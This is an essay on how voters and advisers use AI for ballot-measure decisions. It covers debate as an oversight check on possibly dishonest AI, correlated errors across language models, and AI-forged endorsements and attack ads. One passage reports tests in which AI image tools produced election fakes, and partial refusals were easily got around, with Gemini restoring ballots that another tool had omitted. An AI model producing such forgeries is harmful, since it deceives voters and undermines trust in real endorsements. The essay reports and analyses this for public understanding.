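Debate doesn't always help. In Parrish and colleagues (2022), people who read arguments for two competing answers, followed by a round of rebuttals, did no better on hard reading questions than people who saw no arguments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the experiments to mathematics, coding and logic, with AI models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every task, but it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when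 the debaters had a text the judge hadn't seen. When the judge had all the information but lacked the skill to use it, the results were mixed.

That is a serious limitation for the union's analyst, who has the text of the measure but lacks the skill. Debate should help her most with questions that a quotation can settle, such as whether a clause covers private hospitals. It should help less with a revenue forecast, where both sides can quote real figures but disagree about which economic model to use. The questions in all these experiments also had one right answer, which one of the debaters was defending, whereas both sides in an argument over a tax could be wrong.

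The debaters in these experiments were far weaker than the models of late 2026. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters made judges somewhat more accurate, but this may not continue once the arguments are too hard for the judge to follow.

A debate takes little more than some computing time and an hour of the analyst's attention. But, like an expert's review, it can make things worse when the AI's direct answer is already very reliable. Debate is most useful when she has reason to doubt the AI's honesty or doesn't know how accurate it is.

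### Disclosure and liability

None of these checks helps a voter who doesn't know that the union used AI. Disclosure helps other people decide what to test, though it isn't a test itself. To be of much use, it would have to include which system the analyst used, what she asked it and any checks that she or others made. A note that says only "Prepared with the help of AI" isn't enough, because that will soon be true of nearly every memo.

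Advisers have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. In thirteen experiments reported in *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that participants put less trust in people who disclosed using AI than in people who didn't disclose it. A union that discloses voluntarily may therefore lose influence to one that doesn't, even if its analysis is better. Requiring everyone to disclose would remove part of that disadvantage.

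Disclosure can also make advisers behave worse. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were too high. When the advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. The experiment was about conflicts of interest, not AI, but an analyst who discloses using AI could similarly feel that checking the work is now the reader's responsibility.

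Liability keeps the responsibility with the adviser. A penalty for carelessness, unlike one for lying, gives even an honest adviser a reason to check his analysis. There is some evidence that the prospect of exposure works. Before the 2012 election, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to randomly chosen state legislators, warning that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. These legislators were less likely than others to receive a bad rating or have their accuracy questioned in public. Such criticism was rare in both groups, however, and the letters may have made legislators more cautious about which topics they discussed rather than more accurate.

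Fines haven't stopped lawyers from filing citations that AI invented. A federal judge in New York imposed a widely reported $5,000 fine in 2023, and courts have found hundreds of cases since. The fines may have deterred some lawyers, but nobody knows how many invented citations would have been filed without them. Lawyers can also lose their licences and have opponents who look up their references, while most ballot campaigns face neither check.

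American law also makes it hard to punish false claims about ballot measures. In 2014, a federal appeals court struck down, on free speech grounds, a Minnesota law against knowingly or recklessly making such claims. The ruling had some merit, since a campaign could use such a law to tie up its opponents in legal proceedings in the weeks before a vote. Liability is easier to arrange by contract. For example, a union could require a consultant to repay the fee if a report contained invented sources.

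### Taking a recommendation apart

Suppose the union recommends a no vote because, on its reading of a disputed clause, the measure would cut hospital budgets by $300 million a year. The easiest check is to look up the union's sources, which anyone with an internet connection can do. Anyone with the spreadsheet can also redo the sums. Two opposing lawyers, or two opposing AI models, can test the reading of the clause, although only a court can settle it. The forecaster's record is some evidence of how far to trust the forecast.

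Suppose the measure would also save 200 jobs elsewhere in the state. The union has decided that the hospital money matters more, and no proof, record or debate can show that this is correct. Nor can they show that the union was right to count jobs and hospital budgets but not, say, the effect on rents. An opponent can point out the omission, but whether rents belong in the analysis depends on what people care about.

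The union could at least show how its recommendation depends on its values. At $300 million for 200 jobs, the recommendation makes sense if saving a job is worth less than $1.5 million a year. Most voters would probably agree that it is. If the cut were $10 million, the threshold would be $50,000, and many of the union's own members might vote the other way even if they accepted all its numbers.

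## Rival advisers who consult the same AI models

A voter who can't check the union's recommendation can still compare it with other groups'. If the union, the state taxpayers' association, a newspaper, a consumer group and a business federation have all studied the hospital measure, and four of them oppose it, that should worry her more than the union's opposition alone. But all five may have asked the same AI model, or models that make the same mistakes. Researchers call this shared reliance algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that plant a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease.

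### Why five advisers beat one

Condorcet's argument about majorities, known as the jury theorem, also shows what the voter gains from extra advisers. Suppose all five want what is best for her and each is right 70 percent of the time. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so one adviser's mistake on a measure doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has probability

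10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

A majority of fifteen such advisers is right 95 percent of the time, and that figure approaches 100 percent as more are added. If each adviser were right less than half the time, adding more would make the majority less reliable. The electorate can benefit even if no voter tallies the advisers' recommendations. If there are five advisers and a fifth of voters follow each, the side that most advisers recommend wins, so their separate mistakes tend to cancel out.

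This gain depends on independence. Statisticians measure how much of it remains with the effective number of sources,

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of sources and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, five sources count as five, and if r is 1, they count as one. The formula comes from averaging estimates. Five estimates whose errors correlate at 0.5 reduce random error only as much as 1.7 independent ones would. Adding more sources soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand sources are worth less than two.

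Majority votes work a little differently from averages. Suppose that all five advisers repeat one AI analysis on a share r of measures and work independently on the rest. The AI analysis is right 70 percent of the time, as is each adviser working independently. The correlation between any two advisers' errors is then exactly r.

| Correlation (r) | Effective number of sources | Majority right | All five wrong |
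|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 84% | 0.2% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 80% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 77% | 15% |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 73% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 30% |

As the advisers' errors become more correlated, the majority's accuracy falls slowly, but the risk that all the advisers are wrong together rises very fast. That risk is about one measure in 400 when their errors are independent, and about one in 13 when the correlation is only 0.25.

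### How alike the models' mistakes are

Advisers might hope to stay independent by using models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models make different mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions both got wrong. This way, two good models don't look alike merely because both are usually right.

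On the smaller set of models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company matched more often, but so did more accurate models, even after accounting for shared companies and, where known, shared architecture. A third test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted jobs, gave a similar result. So as advisers move to better models, their remaining mistakes may become more alike.

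Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two people who had never met might both choose them. The statistic also doesn't apply directly to yes-or-no ballot measures, where two advisers who are both wrong always agree. The relevant question there is whether they are wrong about the same measures.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, comes closer to measuring that. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from three different companies, each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Spiro calculated each forecast's error as the probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For the three pairs of models, the errors correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. By the formula above, the three models count as about 1.2 independent sources. Leaving out questions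 whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how many mistakes the models share. If two forecasters both give each of a set of events a 70 percent chance, and 70 percent of them happen, both have an error of −0.3 when an event happens and +0.7 when it doesn't. Their errors correlate perfectly, even though neither could reasonably have done better. Some of the correlation therefore comes from events that nobody could have predicted. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but didn't calculate the correlation between individual forecasters on these questions.

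Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. Spiro took 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and compared the Metaculus community's forecasts before the launch with those from February 2023 onwards. The forecasts moved towards the models', but they also moved towards what eventually happened. After Spiro allowed for that, the remaining shift towards the models' forecasts was small and could easily have been due to chance.

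This is very weak evidence that people resist the models' errors. If the true effect were as large as Spiro's estimate, a test of this size would have only a 23 percent chance of detecting it. ChatGPT had also been available to forecasters for only a few months, and the models that Spiro used for comparison didn't exist yet. Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than those models, so they had less reason to defer than a union analyst who can't do the calculation herself. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) cites field evidence that access to generative AI produced monoculture in the cryptocurrency market, which is at least one hint of influence elsewhere.

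### Tests on newer models

Most of the models in these two studies were out of date by late 2026, but newer ones also share many mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, while nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Panels of people were about twice as independent. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant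 Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) tested five models on a very different task, picking out software that uses cryptography, and found that they were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 5.2 percent of a set of maths problems, more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Chen shows that these correlations aren't enough to work out how often a whole group fails, because some questions may be too hard for every model. On 79 graduate-level science questions, all the models tested failed together on 12.7 percent when they had to write their own answers, but on almost none when they could choose from a list. A ballot measure offers two choices, but the analysis behind a recommendation is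 more like writing an answer than choosing one from a list.

Some of these joint failures may come from errors in the answer key or the grading, like those Ansari and colleagues found in similar tests. If the answers from 67 models don't match the key, the key could well be wrong.

Some models differ in useful ways. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best mix of five AI forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that dropping either one barely reduced the mix's accuracy. Dropping Grok 4 reduced it the most, although Grok 4 was the third-best forecaster on its own. The differences were small and reported without margins of error, but they suggest that an adviser looking for a second opinion shouldn't automatically choose the second-best model.

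It is hard to predict which models will make different errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that eight leading models had very similar patterns of error across 62 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90, while Claude's and Gemini's correlated at only 0.12. But in Kohli's test, Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of all 36 pairs. The studies used different tasks, so two models may well make independent errors on one kind of question but not on another.

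### When opponents agree

Agreement between rivals is normally among the best cues a voter can get. If the union and the taxpayers' association both oppose the hospital measure, self-interest probably doesn't explain it, because their interests usually conflict. Their agreement also suggests that two separate analyses found the same problem, and each group had reason to look for mistakes in the other's work. If both groups relied on the same AI model, their agreement still suggests that self-interest isn't the explanation, but it reflects only one analysis.

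Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how much this matters. If two sources have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors correlate at r, the probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each group's analysis is wrong 10 percent of the time. If the analyses are independent, both are wrong on 1 percent of measures and both are right on 81 percent, so when they agree, they are wrong about 1 time in 82. If their errors correlate at 0.5, they are wrong about 1 time in 17 when they agree. If they share one analysis, they are wrong 1 time in 10. A voter who doesn't know about the shared source would be far too confident in the groups' agreement, and she couldn't learn about it from the ballot.

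Using different kinds of models may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of models to judge the same claims, using 15 models that anyone can download. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. On another measure, that share rose slightly. Each model's error rate mattered at least as much as whether the models' errors overlapped.

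A shared model can also make disagreement more informative. If the union and the association start from the same forecast of hospital budgets and still disagree, they probably want different things, and the voter can follow the one whose aims she shares. But she can do this only if both disclose which analysis they used.

### What the advisers bring themselves

Two groups that use the same model can get different answers. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave copies of one AI model the same survey data and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Their instructions described some copies as pro-immigration and others as anti-immigration, but told every copy to analyse the data rigorously. The two sides tended to reach opposite conclusions. The gap between their estimates was 72 percent as large as the gap between human research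 teams with opposing views. Across this and three other questions, 86 percent of the reports passed an AI review for major errors in method.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), prior beliefs had a modest effect, and instructions to look for supporting evidence had a much larger one. A union and its opponents can therefore probably each get a respectable analysis that supports the answer they want.

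This reduces the risk that everyone repeats one recommendation, but the variety comes from the advisers' motives, which voters could often guess already. It also doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes whichever side is using it. However, if the union and the association have each pushed the model towards their own side and both still get the same bad news about hospital budgets, their agreement is stronger evidence than if both had asked a neutral question.

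Rival advisers who use the same model are most likely to share mistakes about things that neither thought to specify. In a study of AI-assisted programming, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that the choices programmers made themselves stayed varied, while those they left to the model converged on its defaults. Rival groups would probably tell a model whether they care more about jobs or taxes, but they may both accept its defaults on how many years to look ahead or whether to count the effect on rents.

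They can also give the model different facts. The union might add its members' hospital contracts, and the association might add figures from local businesses. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on AI forecasters, reports that giving each forecaster separate evidence helps prevent herding.

Some advisers decide on their position first and use AI only to argue for it. A shared model does little harm in these cases, because the recommendation never depended on the analysis. Californians who used the insurance industry's position as a cue in 1988, for example, weren't relying on the industry's analysis. A shared model is a much bigger problem when voters follow advisers because of their knowledge.

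### One source that is right 90 percent of the time

Someone could accept all of this and still prefer the shared model. If it is right 90 percent of the time, it beats the five independent advisers' 84 percent. Matching it would take nine such advisers, or five who are each right about 75 percent of the time. A voter who follows only one adviser gains even more, because her chance of being right rises from 70 to 90 percent.

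Some evidence supports this view. In Kohli's study, the best single model clearly beat the panel of nine on two of three sets of sentences and tied with it on the third. When Kim and colleagues simulated a job market, employers hired the best people when they used the newest models, even though those models' mistakes were more alike than those of a random mix of models. But advisers first have to know which model is best, and that is difficult when nobody can score the models' predictions about ballot measures.

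The shared model also has to be more accurate than the advisers' majority, not just more accurate than each adviser. Suppose the model is right 75 percent of the time and each of the five advisers, working alone, is right 70 percent of the time. Each adviser would do better by adopting the model's answer, but if all five did so, the majority's accuracy would fall from 84 to 75 percent. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes a similar result for hiring, which Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan published in 2021. Employers can each be right to choose a more accurate shared algorithm and still hire worse people overall.

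Hedden and Raghavan nevertheless think critics exaggerate the dangers of monoculture. People's errors are correlated too, for example because hiring managers overrate attractive candidates. A single system could also combine all the information that the separate systems use. In their simulations such a system did best, although they aren't sure anyone could build one. They add that competition limits the damage, since an employer can gain by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm missed. This last argument is weaker for ballot advice, because employers usually find out whether a new employee is any good, while a union that spots an error in everyone else's analysis may never be able to prove it.

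Even when the shared model is more accurate, its mistakes may be harder to correct. Over 100 measures, the majority of the five independent advisers would be wrong about 16 times, but at least one adviser would dissent on nearly all of those. The shared model would be wrong ten times, but all five advisers would be wrong each time. A dissenting adviser gives journalists a reason to investigate and legislators a reason to reconsider. Without one, a mistake could last for years, and it could spread to ballots in other states if advisers there use the same model.

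Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling the objection that a monoculture may stop people from learning. If every adviser in every state uses a model that wrongly predicts a policy will fail, voters may never try the policy, and nobody will discover the mistake.

Advisers could keep much of the benefit of both approaches by reaching their own conclusions before they consult the model. Suppose five advisers are each right 70 percent of the time, the model is right 90 percent of the time, and all their errors are independent. The best rule is to follow the model unless at least four advisers disagree with it. This gives the right answer 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the model alone.

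The real gain would be smaller, because people and models share some mistakes. Before ChatGPT existed, Metaculus forecasters tended to overestimate the likelihood of the same kinds of events that Spiro's models did, perhaps because the models learned from human writing. That comparison covers only five subject areas, however, and the overlap may be far from complete. In *TimeSeek* (2026), the correlations between AI models' errors and those of prediction markets, where people bet on future events, were only 0.19 to 0.41.

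## Fabricated endorsements and other deceptive cues

So far, every recommendation has come from the adviser the voter thought it came from. Suppose instead that the hospital workers' union opposes the hospital measure, but somebody else makes a video in which the union's president appears to support it. The voter sees the video and votes yes, which is the wrong vote, even though she is right to trust the union because it shares her interests and understands hospitals.

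In a forged endorsement, a real adviser seems to take a position that he never took. An invented adviser, such as a nurse who doesn't exist, has no real position to misrepresent. A front group exists, but its name hides whose interests it serves, as with the insurers' groups in California in 1988. Faked evidence shows a candidate saying or doing something that never happened, so it misleads voters about the candidate rather than about who supports him.

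### What a forgery costs the voter

Suppose that genuine endorsements make a voter right 82 percent of the time, and that someone forges a fifth of the endorsements she sees so that they say the opposite. On the forged fifth, she is right only when the real adviser was wrong, which is 18 percent of the time. Overall, her chance of voting correctly is

0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18 ≈ 0.69.

More generally, if a genuine endorsement makes her right with probability q and a share f are forgeries, the result is

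1/2 + (1 − 2f)(q − 1/2).

Forged endorsements do the most damage to voters who have chosen their advisers well. If a fifth of endorsements are forged, the accuracy of the advice voters receive falls from 95 to 77 percent for a good adviser, but only from 60 to 56 percent for a mediocre one. Forgery does the opposite of verification in Lupia and McCubbins's game, which sometimes replaces an adviser's lie with the truth. Penalizing the adviser for lying can't prevent forgery, because someone else made the false statement.

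An invented adviser starts without this advantage because nobody has learned to trust him. He can still look trustworthy, as the 1998 Santa Monica mailer did with its nonpartisan-looking heading.

The one-fifth share of forged endorsements is illustrative and far above any documented share. If one endorsement in a hundred were forged, the voter's accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point.

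Suppose she tries to protect herself by tossing a coin whenever an endorsement looks suspicious. If she rejects half the forgeries but also a fifth of the genuine endorsements, she is right 67 percent of the time, slightly less often than if she had believed every endorsement. The rule for checking AI analysis applies here too. To do better than believing every endorsement, she must reject forgeries at more than four times the rate at which she rejects genuine endorsements if a fifth are forged, and at more than 99 times the rate if one in a hundred is.

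### Cases from 2024 to 2026

In August 2024, Donald Trump posted AI-generated images that falsely showed the singer Taylor Swift endorsing him. The following month, Swift endorsed his opponent, Kamala Harris, partly because of the fake images. In a statement reproduced in *2024 election ai generated disinformation*, she wrote that they had convinced her to be "very transparent about my actual plans".

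Two years later, an image on Trump's Truth Social account showed the actor Robert De Niro in a shirt reading "Trump Is My President". Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Robert De Niro With 'Trump Is My President' Shirt* (2026) identified it as AI-generated. De Niro is one of Trump's best-known critics, so by Calvert's argument a real endorsement from him would have been very informative. But his well-known criticism of Trump would also have led many people to doubt this one.

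The forgery with the best-known aftermath was a phone call in a voice like President Biden's. *'What a bunch of malarkey'* (Swenson and Weissert, 2024) reported that voters received the call two days before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024. It discouraged them from taking part and falsely suggested that anyone who voted in the primary couldn't vote in November. The call endorsed nobody, but it exploited the same trust as a fake endorsement, since Democrats had reason to believe their party's leader. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1.

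The political consultant behind the call, Steven Kramer, said he wanted to publicise the dangers of AI. Fortune (2024) reported that he denied the call had reduced turnout and pointed out that Biden won easily. Biden's win is weak evidence, because a candidate can lose many votes and still win easily. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in June 2025. The acquittal counts against the argument of a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Prosecutors busted the Biden deepfake without an AI law. That’s the point*, which treats the case as proof that existing law is enough.

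On 23 October 2026, shortly before the midterms, the campaign of Daniel Wong, the Republican interim judge of Fort Bend County, Texas, posted an AI-generated video of Black people thanking him for jobs and food. Pedler (2026), in *Texas Republican judge faces backlash over AI endorsement video*, describes one of them wearing a hat with Wong's name misspelled. Viewers noticed the distortions, and the campaign took the video down. It said that a Black Democrat who supported Wong had made the video with the consent of the people shown. Newsweek hadn't verified this. If it is true, the video used invented scenes to show real support.

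Invented advisers can also gain credibility from a real organisation. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to create seven imaginary reporters and had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a researcher who says that legitimate outlets were publishing the stories. Readers who trusted one of those outlets had no particular reason to check the byline.

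Front groups can deceive voters without AI. In October 2024, an account called Progress 2028 ran Facebook ads that looked as if they came from the Harris campaign. The ads falsely claimed, among other things, that Harris would force gun owners to sell their weapons to the government. Connecticut Public (2024) reported that people in swing states had viewed the ads millions of times, and that a group funded by Elon Musk and others had paid for them. Musk was spending heavily to elect Trump.

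AI can also deliver a genuine endorsement. Cancer had weakened former Illinois congressman Bobby Rush's vocal cords, so he endorsed Jesse Jackson Jr. in an AI-enhanced voice, according to The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*. Jackson lost the 2026 primary, The Daily Signal's *Artificial Intelligence Is Taking Over Political Campaigns* reports. A voter who dismissed the ad because of the AI-enhanced voice would have missed accurate information about whom Rush supported.

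### AI attack ads

Forged endorsements are a small part of what campaigns do with AI. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reported in June that campaigns used AI almost exclusively to attack opponents.

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, has the most systematic count of ads made or enhanced with AI. In May 2026 it had found 33, with about $20 million spent on them. By 4 September it had found 164, with just under $80 million spent, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The count through 11 October was 220 ads and $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026) adds that Republican candidates or groups sponsored 81 percent of these ads and Democrats 12 percent.

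The project says its count is too low, because researchers often can't tell whether an ad used AI. Some of the growth may also come from researchers searching more thoroughly, but the rise since 2024 is far too large for that to explain all of it. The total is still small compared with what campaigns and outside groups spent on advertising, which *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) puts at more than $10 billion.

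Only 27 percent of the 220 ads carried an AI disclaimer. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers find some ads by searching for disclaimers and so are more likely to miss unlabelled ones.

Some of these ads invent scenes. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes one that showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, playing a board game with a card reading "Death to America". Other ads mix real words with invented ones. In March, Senate Republicans' campaign committee released an ad in which an AI version of James Talarico, a Democrat running in Texas, recited his old social media posts and added an invented comment, "So true", according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). A label saying that AI generated the ad doesn't show viewers which words were his.

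### What AI tools will make and recognise

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tested how AI tools handle election falsehoods. Its researchers first gave six chatbots false written claims, such as that voting machines were rigged. All six refused to endorse the claims, even under pressure, though some made factual errors while explaining why.

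The results for images, video and audio were much worse. Ahmed, one of the researchers, reports that every tool tested produced convincing fakes. One was a memo on official-looking federal letterhead with the false claim that millions of ineligible people were on the voter rolls. That comes close to a forged endorsement, because it gives the claim the authority of a real agency. When the researchers asked chatbots whether such fakes were authentic, most got it wrong, even about images they had generated themselves. A suspicious voter who asks a chatbot for help could end up more confident in a forgery.

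California now requires AI companies to label images with data about their origin and to offer free detection tools. But most chatbots don't check for these labels, according to *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026).

The researchers repeated their image tests on six generators in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real improvement at only one company. ChatGPT now answered election fraud prompts with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta's tool produced a fake executive order it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled. Partial refusals were also easy to get around. When asked to show someone tampering with ballots, the tool from Runway, a video company, showed ordinary mail instead, but Gemini then put the ballots back.

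These tests show what the tools will do for a determined researcher, but they don't measure how often people use them this way. They mostly concerned election fraud, so they don't show how readily the same tools would fake a union president's endorsement.

### Whether voters notice, and whether labels help

People seem to be unsure about fakes more often than they are fooled. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 British people a fake video of Barack Obama insulting Trump. About one in six believed it, and about a third weren't sure. The unsure viewers trusted news on social media less afterwards. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger found that fake videos of a political scandal were about as convincing to Americans as the same false story in text or audio. Both experiments used deepfakes made before the current generation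 of AI, so they probably understate how many people a good video would fool in 2026.

In a 2024 study by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, nearly 5,000 Americans and Britons rated news headlines as less accurate when they were labeled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false and whether AI or a person had written them. By the earlier calculation, a label that lowers trust in real and fake endorsements equally does more harm than good when most endorsements are real.

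Viewers also have to see the label. The television station KEYT reported that the label in the Republican committee's Talarico ad appeared in small, faint text in a corner. In a later ad from Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, the label didn't appear until 20 seconds in. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Walker (2026), in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, that even people who know a video is fake may keep the bad feeling it gave them.

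The law professor Nate Persily, quoted in the same article, worries more that politicians will dismiss real recordings as fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such dismissals work in *The Liar's Dividend*, with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a real scandal as misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. People may have become more willing to doubt video since then.

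Fake endorsements should be easier to counter than fake recordings of scandals. A politician has every reason to deny a real recording, so his denial of a fake one settles little. An adviser usually wants people to know his position, so he can correct a fake endorsement by repeating what he actually supports.

### Effects on votes

No study has shown that a forged endorsement changed the result of an election. *Not the AI election* notes that the Biden call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that economic, cultural and personal factors influence votes more than AI content does. Researchers at New York University expected the 2026 attack ads to be better at mobilising voters and raising money than at changing people's choice of candidate.

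These are mostly judgements about AI content in general, and the lack of measured effects doesn't show that there were none. Suppose 5 percent of voters see a forged endorsement of a ballot measure, half of them believe it, and it moves the believers by 20 points, as the 1998 mailer did with independents' voting intentions. The yes vote would then change by half a percentage point, which would decide very few elections. A forger who could choose the closest measure on the ballot and release the video the night before would have a better chance.

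### Laws and lawsuits

By October 2026, four states prohibited some uses of deepfakes in political ads and 27 more required disclosure, according to Solender. No federal law specifically covered AI-generated political ads.

These laws don't fit forged endorsements well. The Utah proposal in *Prohibiting AI Election Interference* (Balderree, 2026) would ban realistic deepfakes in the 45 days before an election if the person depicted hadn't consented. It would cover a fake video of a union president, but perhaps not one of an invented nurse, since no real person is depicted. It wouldn't cover a false endorsement written as text.

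Courts have also resisted broad bans. In 2024, California passed one law against distributing deceptive election deepfakes and another requiring large platforms to remove or label them. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with a clone of Harris's voice, challenged both laws. In August 2025, a federal judge struck them down, ruling that the first violated free speech and the second conflicted with federal protection for platforms.

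A narrower rule against false claims of support may have better prospects. Minnesota forbids knowingly false claims that a party or organisation supports a candidate or ballot question, regardless of the technology used, and a state appeals court upheld this law in 2017. In 2014, a federal court struck down a different Minnesota law, which covered false claims about the ballot measures themselves. It is also much easier to establish whether a union endorsed a measure than what the measure would do.

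Most of the legal threats in 2026 came from targets of attack ads. Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic candidate in Wisconsin, sent her opponent a cease-and-desist letter over a video that showed her saying things she hadn't said, and he answered with an AI-generated duck yelling "cease and desist". Texas bans such ads within 30 days of an election, which leaves the rest of the campaign uncovered. Vikki Goodwin filed a criminal complaint there against Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick. Walker (2026), in *The AI deepfake election is starting to get litigious*, reports that Goodwin wanted the 30 days counted back from the start of early voting. Patrick's campaign removed the ads but called them "obvious parody".

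### Platform rules and authentication

Google began requiring labels on realistic AI content in election ads in late 2023, and Meta followed in January 2024. These ad rules don't apply to ordinary posts, such as Wong's video or the De Niro image. AI companies' policies also varied in 2026. When the Brennan Center's researchers tested Grok, it responded that election disinformation "isn't listed in disallowed activities", though chatbots don't reliably describe their makers' rules.

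Confirming genuine endorsements may be more practical than hunting for fake ones. An adviser can publish all its positions in one well-known place, or attach a digital signature that shows who issued a statement. Voters can then check one source instead of examining a video for distortions. This doesn't protect against front groups, which can sign their own statements, and it helps only voters who check.

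California's ballot already lets voters check some endorsements. A voter who received a video of Bernie Sanders supporting Proposition 41 could have found his name among the opponents printed beside the measure. Nobody had submitted names for Proposition 5, so she would have had nothing on the ballot to compare a similar video with.

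## Whether democratic consent can rest on deference

Suppose the hospital union's endorsement is genuine, its analysis is right, and a voter who follows it votes as she would have after a month of study. By Lupia's definition, her vote is competent. But if the measure passes, it will bind everyone in the state, including people who voted against it, and she couldn't tell them why it should. Some philosophers think a busy society can reasonably govern itself this way, while others think people living under laws chosen this way aren't really governing themselves.

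### Citizens choose the aims

Christiano (2012), in *Deliberative Systems*, starts from Downs's problem that people with jobs and families can't also master public policy. He argues that they can still be "in the driver's seat" if they choose society's basic aims and decide how to trade them off. Politicians, officials and experts then work out how to achieve those aims. Choosing aims takes less expertise, because people learn a lot about values and their own interests from everyday life.

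The experts may pursue some other aim or make mistakes, and Christiano describes four mechanisms that can prevent this. Members of a party or a union tend to share aims, so they can trust each other without constant monitoring. Their knowledge also overlaps, so an economist can explain a forecast to a policy analyst, who explains it to a politician or journalist, who explains it to voters. Detail gets lost at each step, but each person understands enough to catch some of the previous person's mistakes. Rival parties employ experts who look for errors. Experts who make serious errors can lose their reputation or their access to politicians.

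In Christiano's model, even lawmakers don't have to understand the theory they act on. The expert community rules out theories that have little support among experts, and politicians may choose any of the rest, even without a good reason to prefer it. Christiano presents this as a way democracy can work, without claiming that it always does.

The model was designed for elections, where voters choose between packages of aims. On a ballot measure they choose a means instead, but they can still apply the model by following an adviser whose aims they share, as supporters of the billionaire tax could by following Sanders.

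But aims and means aren't always separate. *Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy* quotes the philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection that "many important political debates do not fit this picture at all". Oregon's Measure 73 is an example. If the aim of its 25-year sentence for repeat sex offenders is to deter crime, experts can say whether it works. But if a voter thinks those offenders deserve 25 years, the sentence is itself the aim, and evidence about deterrence won't settle the matter for her.

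### Trust that someone else has checked

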